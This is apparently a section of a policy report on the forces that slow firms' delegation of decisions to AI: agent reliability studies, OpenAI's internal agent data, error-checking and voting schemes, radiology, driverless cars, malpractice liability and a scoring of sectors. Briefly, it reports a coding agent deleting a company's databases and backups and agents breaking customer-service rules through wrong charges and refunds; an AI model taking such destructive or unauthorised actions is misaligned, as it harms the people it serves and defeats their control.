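A time horizon averages over many tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent would do the same task equally well each time. To test this, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that have to search the web and work with files. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and deliberately made the agents' tools fail.

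Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased a request without changing its meaning.

Recent models got better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they did not get noticeably better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse. A firm needs an agent that can tell the difference if it wants the agent to handle easy cases and pass doubtful ones to a person. If an agent succeeds on 90% of cases and reports 90% confidence in every case, its confidence is accurate on average, but the firm can't use it to identify the 10% that fail.

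The scores measure something different from a, the error rate that matters in the delegation condition, so these findings support the sceptics less than they seem to. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors deliberately separated reliability from accuracy. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets full marks for consistency on it. If an update lets it succeed four times out of five, its consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0.36, even though the firm would prefer the updated agent. Reliability can therefore improve only slightly while the number of mistakes falls a lot.

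The safety results were also more encouraging than the headline result. The newest models broke the customer service rules much less often, and serious violations were rare, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. The researchers used an AI judge to detect violations, and they acknowledge that two tests, each run with one software set-up, can't represent most of the work agents do.

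Khanal and colleagues tested how performance changes with task length by giving ten open-source models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The tasks ranged from under five minutes of human work to over two hours, and the researchers scored the fraction of each task that the agent completed. Software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Turning a long pile of documents into a table may be tedious for a person without being much harder for an agent, whereas a change in one part of a program can break another.

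In up to 19% of runs, the most capable models started calling tools in no sensible order part-way through the task. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the models' more ambitious plans. Giving agents a memory of earlier steps did not improve any of the ten models' performance on long tasks. The study tested only models with public weights, and the performance of more advanced agents may decline less steeply as tasks get longer.

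### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Tests of AI agents tend to be tidier than real jobs. Nathan Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks all have answers a computer can score, rarely limit the agent's resources, involve no other agents and seldom punish a single mistake. A brake that depends on how much harm mistakes do should be strongest in work that such tests leave out.

OpenAI has published figures from its own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own:

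| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI also found that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people need a lot of effort to correct.

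In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses this data to argue that famous forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates that extend METR's results to the newest models give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure is generous because he raised it to allow for faulty tools and for researchers who set ambiguous or impossible tasks.

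Some of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as five hours might therefore count as half an hour at OpenAI. Even a tenfold difference can't explain all of a 33-fold gap, and Naam reasonably attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work.

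OpenAI's figures are also consistent with a falling hazard. With a constant hazard, agents that complete 46% of three-hour tasks would complete 21% of six-hour tasks, well below the reported 35%. A Weibull curve through the two reported October figures, taking three and six hours as the typical task lengths, gives an 80% horizon of about ten minutes, in the same range as Naam's estimate.

The figures give less support to his claim that progress is much slower than forecast. He compares 80% horizons from June to October. The same rough calculation for the 50% horizon gives about 37 minutes in March and 2.3 hours in October. That is a doubling time of a little under four months, which is close to METR's trend, though from a much lower starting point. Any curve based on two broad categories of task is weak evidence, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents during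 those months. Still, an agent can be improving very quickly even if it fails at more than half of its three-hour tasks.

OpenAI's researchers also use agents without waiting for them to become reliable. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, up 62% from September. These researchers are experts who can often spot bad work, and a failed experiment doesn't harm customers. Unreliability seems to have limited which tasks they leave entirely to agents much more than how often they use agents.

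### How cheap checks loosen the brake

An unreliable agent can be useful if something catches its mistakes. For example, if an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps in the monthly accounts, it has a 37% chance of closing them correctly. If a second program checks each step, catches 90% of the errors, and has the agent correct them, the error rate falls to 0.1% a step and the chance of closing the accounts correctly rises to 90%, although the agent is no better than before.

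The result depends on the checker making different mistakes from the agent. If both come from the same model, they may misread the same tax rule. Suppose the checker misses half of the agent's errors entirely and catches 90% of the rest. The error rate then falls only to 0.55%, and the agent closes the accounts correctly 58% of the time. Adding another checker that misses the same half raises this to just 60%. A second checker that was independent of both the agent and the first checker, and caught 90% of the remaining errors, would raise the success rate to 95%.

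A firm can also check the finished work and start again if it is wrong. If an agent succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. A 50% success rate may therefore still be useful if the firm can recognise a correct result, as software developers can when they have good automatic tests. But more attempts don't help with a task that the agent fails every time, and the GPT-4o results suggest that such tasks are common.

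*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, and an agent that got 99% of moves right would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

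MAKER split the puzzle into single moves and asked a language model for each one separately, so a confused answer couldn't affect the next. For every move, it collected several answers and accepted one only when it led by a set number of votes. It also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were often wrong. It completed the puzzle without error.

Voting is powerful because each extra vote multiplies the protection. If each answer is right 99% of the time, all wrong answers agree with one another, and MAKER requires a lead of v votes, the chance of accepting the wrong move is:

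1 / (1 + 99^v)

With a lead of three votes, the error rate is about one in a million per move, which gives a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle. With a lead of four, the chance is 99%. The extra vote lowers the error rate per move about a hundredfold, which would otherwise require a much more accurate model.

Few real jobs suit this approach as well as the puzzle does. The researchers gave the model a known method for solving the puzzle, every move has one right answer, and the position of the discs provides all the information the model needs to find it. Voting also fails if the model is usually wrong about a particular move, because more votes then make the wrong answer look more certain. Splitting the monthly accounts into small steps and voting on each one would help with copying figures but not with deciding whether a customer is likely to pay a disputed bill.

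Where automatic checks work, they also change who does the checking. The hypothetical firm from the first section pays a reviewer $25 a decision to reduce the AI's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, and gains $14 a decision by delegating. If a program could do the same checking for 50 cents a decision, the firm would gain $38.50 with no more errors than before, and would have no reason to keep a person involved. Anthropic made a similar change when it replaced most of Claude Code's approval requests with an automated check.

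### Work that is hard to check

Many important decisions have no equivalent of a software test. An employer that rejects an applicant never learns how well that person would have done the job. A hospital may discover that it sent a patient home too early, but not that it kept another a week longer than necessary. Some checks come too late to help, as when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's databases and backups in nine seconds.

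AI also seems to be improving more slowly at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that for its November update, METR asked models to design new ways of testing AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take years to recognise.

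This gives the sceptics some support. If the lack of a way to check an agent's work makes the agent hard both to train and to supervise, unreliability should persist longest in work that needs judgement. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that firms demand more reliability as they give agents more autonomy. They note that coding assistants spread widely despite their faults because a person usually reviews the code. An agent that fails unpredictably in one case out of ten may be a good assistant, but they would not let it act alone.

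A firm will follow that advice only if it knows how often its agent fails. When an accounting agent posts an entry to the wrong account, the books may not balance and someone will notice. When a hiring agent turns away good applicants, the firm sees only the people it hired, who may be competent, so it can easily conclude that the agent makes few mistakes. Unreliability then does not discourage delegation, because the firm relies on its own estimate of the error rate, which may be far below the true rate.

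## How the brakes worked in radiology and driverless cars

Capable AI has already faced all five brakes in radiology and driving. Forecasters overestimated how quickly machines would take over both jobs. American hospitals still have a radiologist read almost every scan, but Alphabet's Waymo carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Comparing the two fields helps show which brakes caused the delays and what ended them.

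### Radiology since Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, he expected computers to replace them within five years. In *When AIs outperform doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) thought that if hospitals began replacing radiologists with AI, their pay might drop at first and demand for them could eventually shrink to near zero.

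Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third in that decade, so most of the increase was inflation, but pay still grew in real terms.

By September 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three quarters of all the medical AI it had cleared. Only a few medical AI systems are allowed to interpret an image without a doctor, and Mousa's example, the retinal test IDx-DR, does an eye doctor's job rather than a radiologist's. Nearly all the others advise a radiologist or sort the queue of scans. By one 2024 estimate, 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had started to pilot or deploy it reported a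 high degree of success.

### Why hospitals kept their radiologists

Much of the delay came from the software. Most models look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans. Models also do worse when they are used in a new hospital, where the equipment and patients differ, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points. Among the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

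An older generation of radiology software spread widely once approval and payment stopped being obstacles, whether or not it worked. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it. That payment led radiologists to use it on about 74% of mammograms by 2010. But researchers who studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding any more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

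Medicare still pays for some AI analysis. *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), a company announcement, says hospitals can bill Medicare for outpatient analysis of lung nodules and of calcium in the heart arteries. The software assists a doctor. According to Mousa, a hospital that wanted AI to read scans alone would have to push for exceptions to the usual billing and credentialing rules.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time on it, and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the reading in a department of 100 radiologists, the other work would still need 64 of them. If cheaper, faster scans then led doctors to order 60% more, and the other work grew in proportion, the department would need 102 radiologists.

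A 60% rise is plausible because imaging per insured American patient grew by that much between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital systems. At Vancouver General Hospital, going digital made radiologists 98% more productive at CT scans within a year, and nobody lost their job. But one reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. AI could replace far more of their work.

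Approval and insurance matter most for scans that no doctor reads. The FDA requires the maker of an autonomous system to show that it will reject any image it can't handle, such as a blurred one. Malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and Mousa quotes standard wording that excludes diagnoses "generated autonomously by software". The maker of IDx-DR addressed this gap by promising to reimburse clinics for harm from the system's misclassifications if they used it exactly as labeled.

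Even together, approval, payment and a promise to cover the damages did not make autonomous eye tests common. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for these tests between 2018 and mid-2023 in the United States, where more than 35 million people have diabetes. The billing code for the tests dates only from 2021, so the count may understate later use.

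The American evidence suggests that technical limits and radiologists' other work explain most of the demand for them, while approval and insurance explain why a doctor signs even the easiest reports. For most of the past decade, though, few hospitals had software good enough for those two brakes to make much difference.

### Reading normal scans without a doctor

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disputes that AI is ready.

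Breast cancer screening is the most likely place to start handing decisions to AI, because most mammograms are normal and a hospital could let AI clear those. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* estimates how many cancers this would miss. In one calculation, AI would have ruled out cancer in 85,220 mammograms, including 223 from women who had it. Radiologists had also missed 82 of those cancers, but they recalled the other 141 women for more tests.

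Radiologists had missed 66 of the cancers that the AI kept for human review. Even if the AI's warning had helped them find 70% of these, the new arrangement would have missed 95 more cancers than ordinary screening, or about one for every 900 mammograms that the AI cleared. A rule requiring a radiologist would have protected patients from that system.

Other systems may do better. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists who used software from the company Vara found 17.6% more cancers than those who didn't, without recalling more women. But the radiologists chose when to use the software and still read every scan, so the study did not show what it would miss on its own.

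In September 2026 Vara nevertheless obtained European certification, valid in 32 countries, to report normal breast screens without direct review by a radiologist, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). The certificate lets hospitals buy the product for this use, but screening programmes will decide whether to drop a human reader.

American developers have concentrated on making the radiologist faster. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes software that looks for several kinds of abnormality at once, addressing one of the main limits of older models. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that its system for drafting X-ray reports had received the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which speeds up a review but isn't an approval. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) reported the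 same step for a similar product in November. Aidoc says clinicians will still give final approval. It also cites a finding that the wait for outpatient scan results more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, so hospitals have a reason to make that approval quick.

### Permission to drive without a driver

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a driverless car before it carries passengers. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states decide what may operate on their roads.

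California gives driverless car companies permission in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. It also requires proof that the company can pay $5 million in damages. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. The city objected, partly because stalled cars had got in the way of fire engines.

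Arizona required much less than California, so it provides a rough test of how much the permits mattered. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and chose the Phoenix area for its first driverless service, but didn't open it to the general public until October 2020. Permits can't explain most of those eleven years. The cars weren't reliable enough, and the company needed time to establish when they were. California's stricter process may account for some of the three more years before Waymo could charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, although the city is also harder to drive in.

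### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV also said that Cruise had not at first shown officials the video of the car dragging a pedestrian, but Cruise disputed this. On 26 October, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November.

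Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to federal safety regulators over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. Press reports put its settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million. GM had spent far more than that on Cruise, over $10 billion, by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing permission to run driverless cars clearly hurt Cruise more than these payments did, but the crash wasn't the only reason the business ended. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand, as well as growing competition.

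Official approval worked here as the sceptics hope, but it depended on California having a permit to suspend and on officials learning what the car had done. The suspension stopped only Cruise. Waymo, which had a better record, kept its permits and took over much of the market.

### Waymo's safety record

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company calculated that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. By February 2026, it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

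Waymo did that analysis itself, and even 127 million miles is too few to say much about deaths. The US has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so at the national average there would be only one or two in the distance Waymo covered.

Insurance claims offer another measure. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles with claims against ordinary private cars in the same areas. The human figures came from a database of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles held by the reinsurer Swiss Re:

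| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Some of those private cars were old, so the researchers also compared Waymo with recent models, many of which brake automatically in an emergency. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%.

Employees of Waymo and Swiss Re wrote the study, so it isn't independent, and both injury claims were still open when they wrote it. But Waymo then drove mostly on city streets, while the human figures included motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. That difference would tend to make Waymo look worse. The gap is too large for the small number of claims to explain, and it suggests that the AI's error rate in these cities is well below the human one.

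### The Tesla verdict and the insurance discount

Liability has had a less obvious effect on cars that still need a human driver. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system steering. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

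Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, and Tesla told drivers to stay alert. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use it on roads it wasn't built for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and held the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

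The jury did not blame only the driver who was supposed to be watching. The verdict makes nominal oversight a weaker defence for the company that sells the system, but it doesn't necessarily discourage delegation. A company can respond by monitoring drivers better or by removing the driver altogether. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, about six weeks before the verdict, with an employee in each car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without one.

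That same month, the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about 50% less per mile when Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving system was in control. A driver who pays 10 cents a mile for insurance would save $250 a year by letting the software drive 5,000 miles. The discount gives owners a financial reason to delegate the driving. They must still supervise the system, but they get the discount regardless of how carefully they do so.

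### When refusing to delegate becomes negligent

The delegation condition predicts this reversal because a firm that pays for its mistakes saves money by delegating once the AI's error rate falls below the human's. Negligence law can strengthen the incentive to delegate, since a court may decide that a careful firm would have used the safer system.

The basic rule is that common practice is evidence of reasonable care but no defence for leaving out an obvious and affordable precaution. It comes from *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugs without working radios that Kierans and colleagues cite. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

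In a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A firm is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < PL

In the invented example from the first section, the improved AI prevents an average of $40 of harm per decision and costs $39 less than the human. Switching to the AI is therefore a precaution that saves money, and under Hand's formula the firm would struggle to justify keeping the human.

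American doctors long had more protection than tug owners. They could defend themselves by showing that they had followed the custom of their profession, which often meant only the custom of doctors in similar towns. That protection has weakened. Froomkin and colleagues report that by 2000 a dozen states had expressly rejected deference to medical custom, and nine others had redefined the duty as what a reasonable doctor would do. Courts can also change the standard quickly for an important new technology. For example, they soon treated failing to X-ray a suspected fracture as obvious negligence.

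Froomkin and colleagues argue that AI diagnosis will follow the same path. Once an AI is demonstrably better than doctors at a particular diagnosis, a hospital that doesn't use it will risk a lawsuit whenever a doctor gets that diagnosis wrong. At first, it may be safest for a doctor to work with the AI. If the AI improves until the doctor adds nothing, the AI alone will meet the standard of care. A doctor who then overrules it will take what they call "a terrible malpractice risk".

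Froomkin and colleagues see a danger in hospitals no longer using human diagnosticians. Fewer doctors would learn the skill, and nearly all new medical records would reflect what the AI decided. If the AI consistently mistook one disease for another and doctors treated patients accordingly, the records might contain no cases in which anyone tried the right treatment, so doctors and developers might not notice the mistake. Froomkin and colleagues would change the law so that good care requires meaningful participation by a doctor. They admit this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for both the AI and the doctor.

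### What mock jurors think of doctors who overrule AI

Too few malpractice cases involving AI have reached court to test this argument, so researchers have asked people to judge hypothetical ones. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with advice from an AI. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

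A doctor who followed the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77, and one who rejected it scored 3.87. This is a large effect, equal to 1.14 standard deviations. But the doctor who rejected that advice also gave five times the standard dose, which jurors might dislike whatever the AI had recommended. It is more revealing to compare doctors who gave the same standard dose, with the AI agreeing in one case and disagreeing in the other. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany, which makes this comparison possible for four groups:

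| Who judged the doctor | AI agreed with the standard dose | AI disagreed | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 0.8 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.3 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 0.2 |
| 248 German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.2, not statistically significant |

The last three effect sizes are calculated from the published averages. The German doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Every group rated ordinary care somewhat worse when it went against the AI's advice than when the AI supported it, although the difference among the German doctors could be due to chance. The effect among Americans was much smaller in 2023 than in 2020. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the second study found no meaningful difference between following and rejecting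 that advice. Jurors therefore seem to put some pressure on doctors to agree with AI, but much less than Froomkin and colleagues foresee for a machine proven to perform better.

The pressure looks stronger in radiology, where an AI may have flagged what the doctor missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain-bleed case, according to the results published in *NEJM AI*, about 73% found the radiologist liable if an AI had flagged the scan, compared with 56% if there was no AI and 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed.

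The hospital can reduce this risk by changing how the radiologist works. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 study by some of the same researchers, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty if the radiologist had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Liability can therefore encourage hospitals to pay for an independent human reading, but reading every scan twice uses up much of the time AI was meant to save. The researchers had earlier found that telling jurors how often the AI is wrong also made them more lenient.

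Doctors can avoid the problem by deferring to the AI. Suppose an AI flags a scan that a radiologist thinks is clear, the flag has a one-in-5,000 chance of being right, and a missed bleed would do $1 million of harm. The expected harm from ignoring the flag is $200. A follow-up scan costs $500, so it isn't worth doing. But the radiologist has a reason to order it anyway, because the patient or their insurer pays for it and the radiologist could be sued over a missed bleed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that such incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI and that patients face anxiety and extra tests as a result. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

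These experiments are a limited guide to real trials, because participants read a short description online and didn't hear rival experts or deliberate with other jurors. Most malpractice cases settle before a jury decides them, but the expected verdict still influences the settlement, and hospitals may write their rules with likely verdicts in mind.

### Rare, strange and shared failures

A lower average error rate doesn't determine who is liable for a particular error, as Berz (2026) argues for English law in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. English courts judge negligence by whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did and whether that opinion is logical. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient. Berz argues that doctors should have no duty to use an AI unless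 regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge when it applies.

She also warns that better averages can hide worse care for some patients. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 1% of 10,000 patients, or 100 people. An AI cuts the rate to 0.5% for 9,600 of them but raises it to 4% for the other 400, who have a condition that was rare in its training data. Total errors fall from 100 to 64, but errors in the small group rise from 4 to 16. A doctor who overruled the AI for one of those 400 patients could have been right.

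Berz accepts that once a body such as NICE recommends an AI and doctors have the information they need, they should normally use it and should have to explain a refusal by more than unease about the technology. Her argument therefore delays the point at which this brake starts pushing doctors towards using AI, more than it prevents it. The people who decide what counts as good practice would determine when that happens.

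Even after that point, an AI can make mistakes that a person wouldn't. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says this about scans in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. In the Cruise crash, the car pulled over with the woman it had just hit still underneath, which few drivers would do if they knew they had hit someone. A company can't answer such a victim's claim by proving that its cars avoid many other crashes. If the victim claims that the software was defective, the court will usually ask whether a safer design was available.

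Pressure to defer to the AI makes these mistakes harder to catch. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, gave radiologists deliberately wrong AI results. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of the abnormalities. When the AI wrongly reported that there was nothing to find, they missed between 20.7% and 33%. A law that punishes doctors for overruling a correct AI may also stop them from correcting its mistakes.

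Software can also make the same mistake in every car, and insurers worry about such correlated losses. The Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times during the school year that began in August 2025. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo updated its software to prevent them. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles that December.

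Later that month, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and that too many requests had arrived at once. The company had to suspend its service. Its low crash rate would be a poor defence if one of the stopped cars had delayed an ambulance.

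## Which sectors are protected and which are exposed

Radiology and driving both have victims who can sue, officials who can refuse permission, and insurers with money at stake. Many of the decisions that firms now hand to AI have few of these. The mechanisms described so far suggest seven tests of whether the brakes will slow delegation in a given sector:

- An identifiable victim. If nobody knows that they were harmed, or each person loses too little to claim, the firm pays almost nothing.
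- A traceable cause. The victim has to connect the loss to the AI's decision.
- A defendant who can pay. Immunity, a contract that caps damages or an empty bank account all lower the liability share.
- Required approval or a licence. An official must allow the system, or only a licensed person may decide.
- Required insurance. A firm that must be insured has to accept its insurer's terms or stop.
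- Output that is costly to check. Cheap checks can make even an unreliable AI worth using.
- Little competition on speed. If the fastest firm wins, every minute of human review costs business.

In the table, each sector gets one point for each test it passes, half a point for each it partly passes and none for each it fails. The scores are judgments made for this report, not measurements. They apply to each sector's central decisions in the United States, such as how to treat a patient or whom to hire.

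| Sector | Score out of 7 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation and nuclear power | 6.5 | Passes every test, except that no operator could pay for the worst nuclear accident |
| Medicine | 6 | Illness can hide the cause of harm, and only some states make doctors insure themselves |
| Law | 4.5 | Clients can trace a bad filing to a lawyer who can pay, but few states require insurance, people may use AI on their own cases, some work is cheap to check, and clients want it quickly |
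| Banking and credit | 4 | Banks can pay, supervisors examine their models, and bad loans take years to show, but rejected applicants struggle to prove a mistake and trading rewards speed |
| Hiring | 3 | Employers can pay, but applicants rarely know why they lost, no official approves the software, and employers don't see their own mistakes |
| Customer service | 2.5 | Chat logs show what the AI told the customer, but most losses are too small to pursue |
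| Personal agents | 2 | No rival forces people to use one, but users have little money to pay for harm, and nobody has to approve or insure the agent |
| Software | 1.5 | Records show which change caused a fault, but licences cap damages, tests make checking cheap, and rivals release quickly |
| AI development | 1.5 | Developers have money and detailed logs, and some research is hard to check, but internal use has no customer, licence or outside approval |
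| Military | 1.5 | Realistic testing is difficult and officials review new weapons, but victims can rarely sue and slow decisions can lose battles |

Adding up the points gives every test equal weight, but the tests aren't equally important. A law that reserves a decision for people can matter more than the other six tests combined, and a gap of half a point means little. Scores can also differ within a sector. For example, a hospital's decisions about which unpaid bills to pursue would score closer to customer service than to surgery.

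A sector with a high score can still be automated. For decades, autopilots have flown airliners for most of each journey, but regulators certify the equipment and two pilots sit at the controls. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody could yet show that leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having two. Airlines would save money by needing fewer pilots, but they can't make that change without regulators' approval.

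### Two mixed cases

Banking includes one of the more cautious uses of automated decisions and one of the least cautious. In 2011 American bank supervisors told banks to have each important model tested by people who had not built it, and to keep checking it in use. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles a rejected applicant to the main reasons for the decision, so a bank that can't say why its AI refused a loan is in legal trouble even if the refusal was right. This makes it riskier to use a system that nobody can explain.

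Trading firms handed their decisions to computers long ago. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital made about four million unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Knight bore nearly all of that loss itself and survived only because investors rescued it, before a rival bought it. Other firms kept letting computers place orders without a person approving each one, because a person needs seconds and competing computers need a fraction of a millisecond. The Securities and Exchange Commission didn't ask firms to add such approval, but it fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate automatic limits, which a 2010 rule required.

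In hiring, the losses are spread across many applicants, so each loses little. Suppose a faulty screening tool turns away 20,000 qualified applicants, each of whom had a one-in-50 chance of a job worth $10,000 more to them than their next best offer. Each loses $200 on average, too little to justify suing alone. Together they lose $4 million, enough to interest a law firm if a court allows a group claim, as one has in the Workday case.

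Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to publish a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked at 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law applies only if the tool substantially replaces or assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them.

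### Software

Software companies rarely pay the full cost of their mistakes, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled thousands of flights and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of Delta's figure. Delta sued anyway, alleging gross negligence, to which such caps may not apply.

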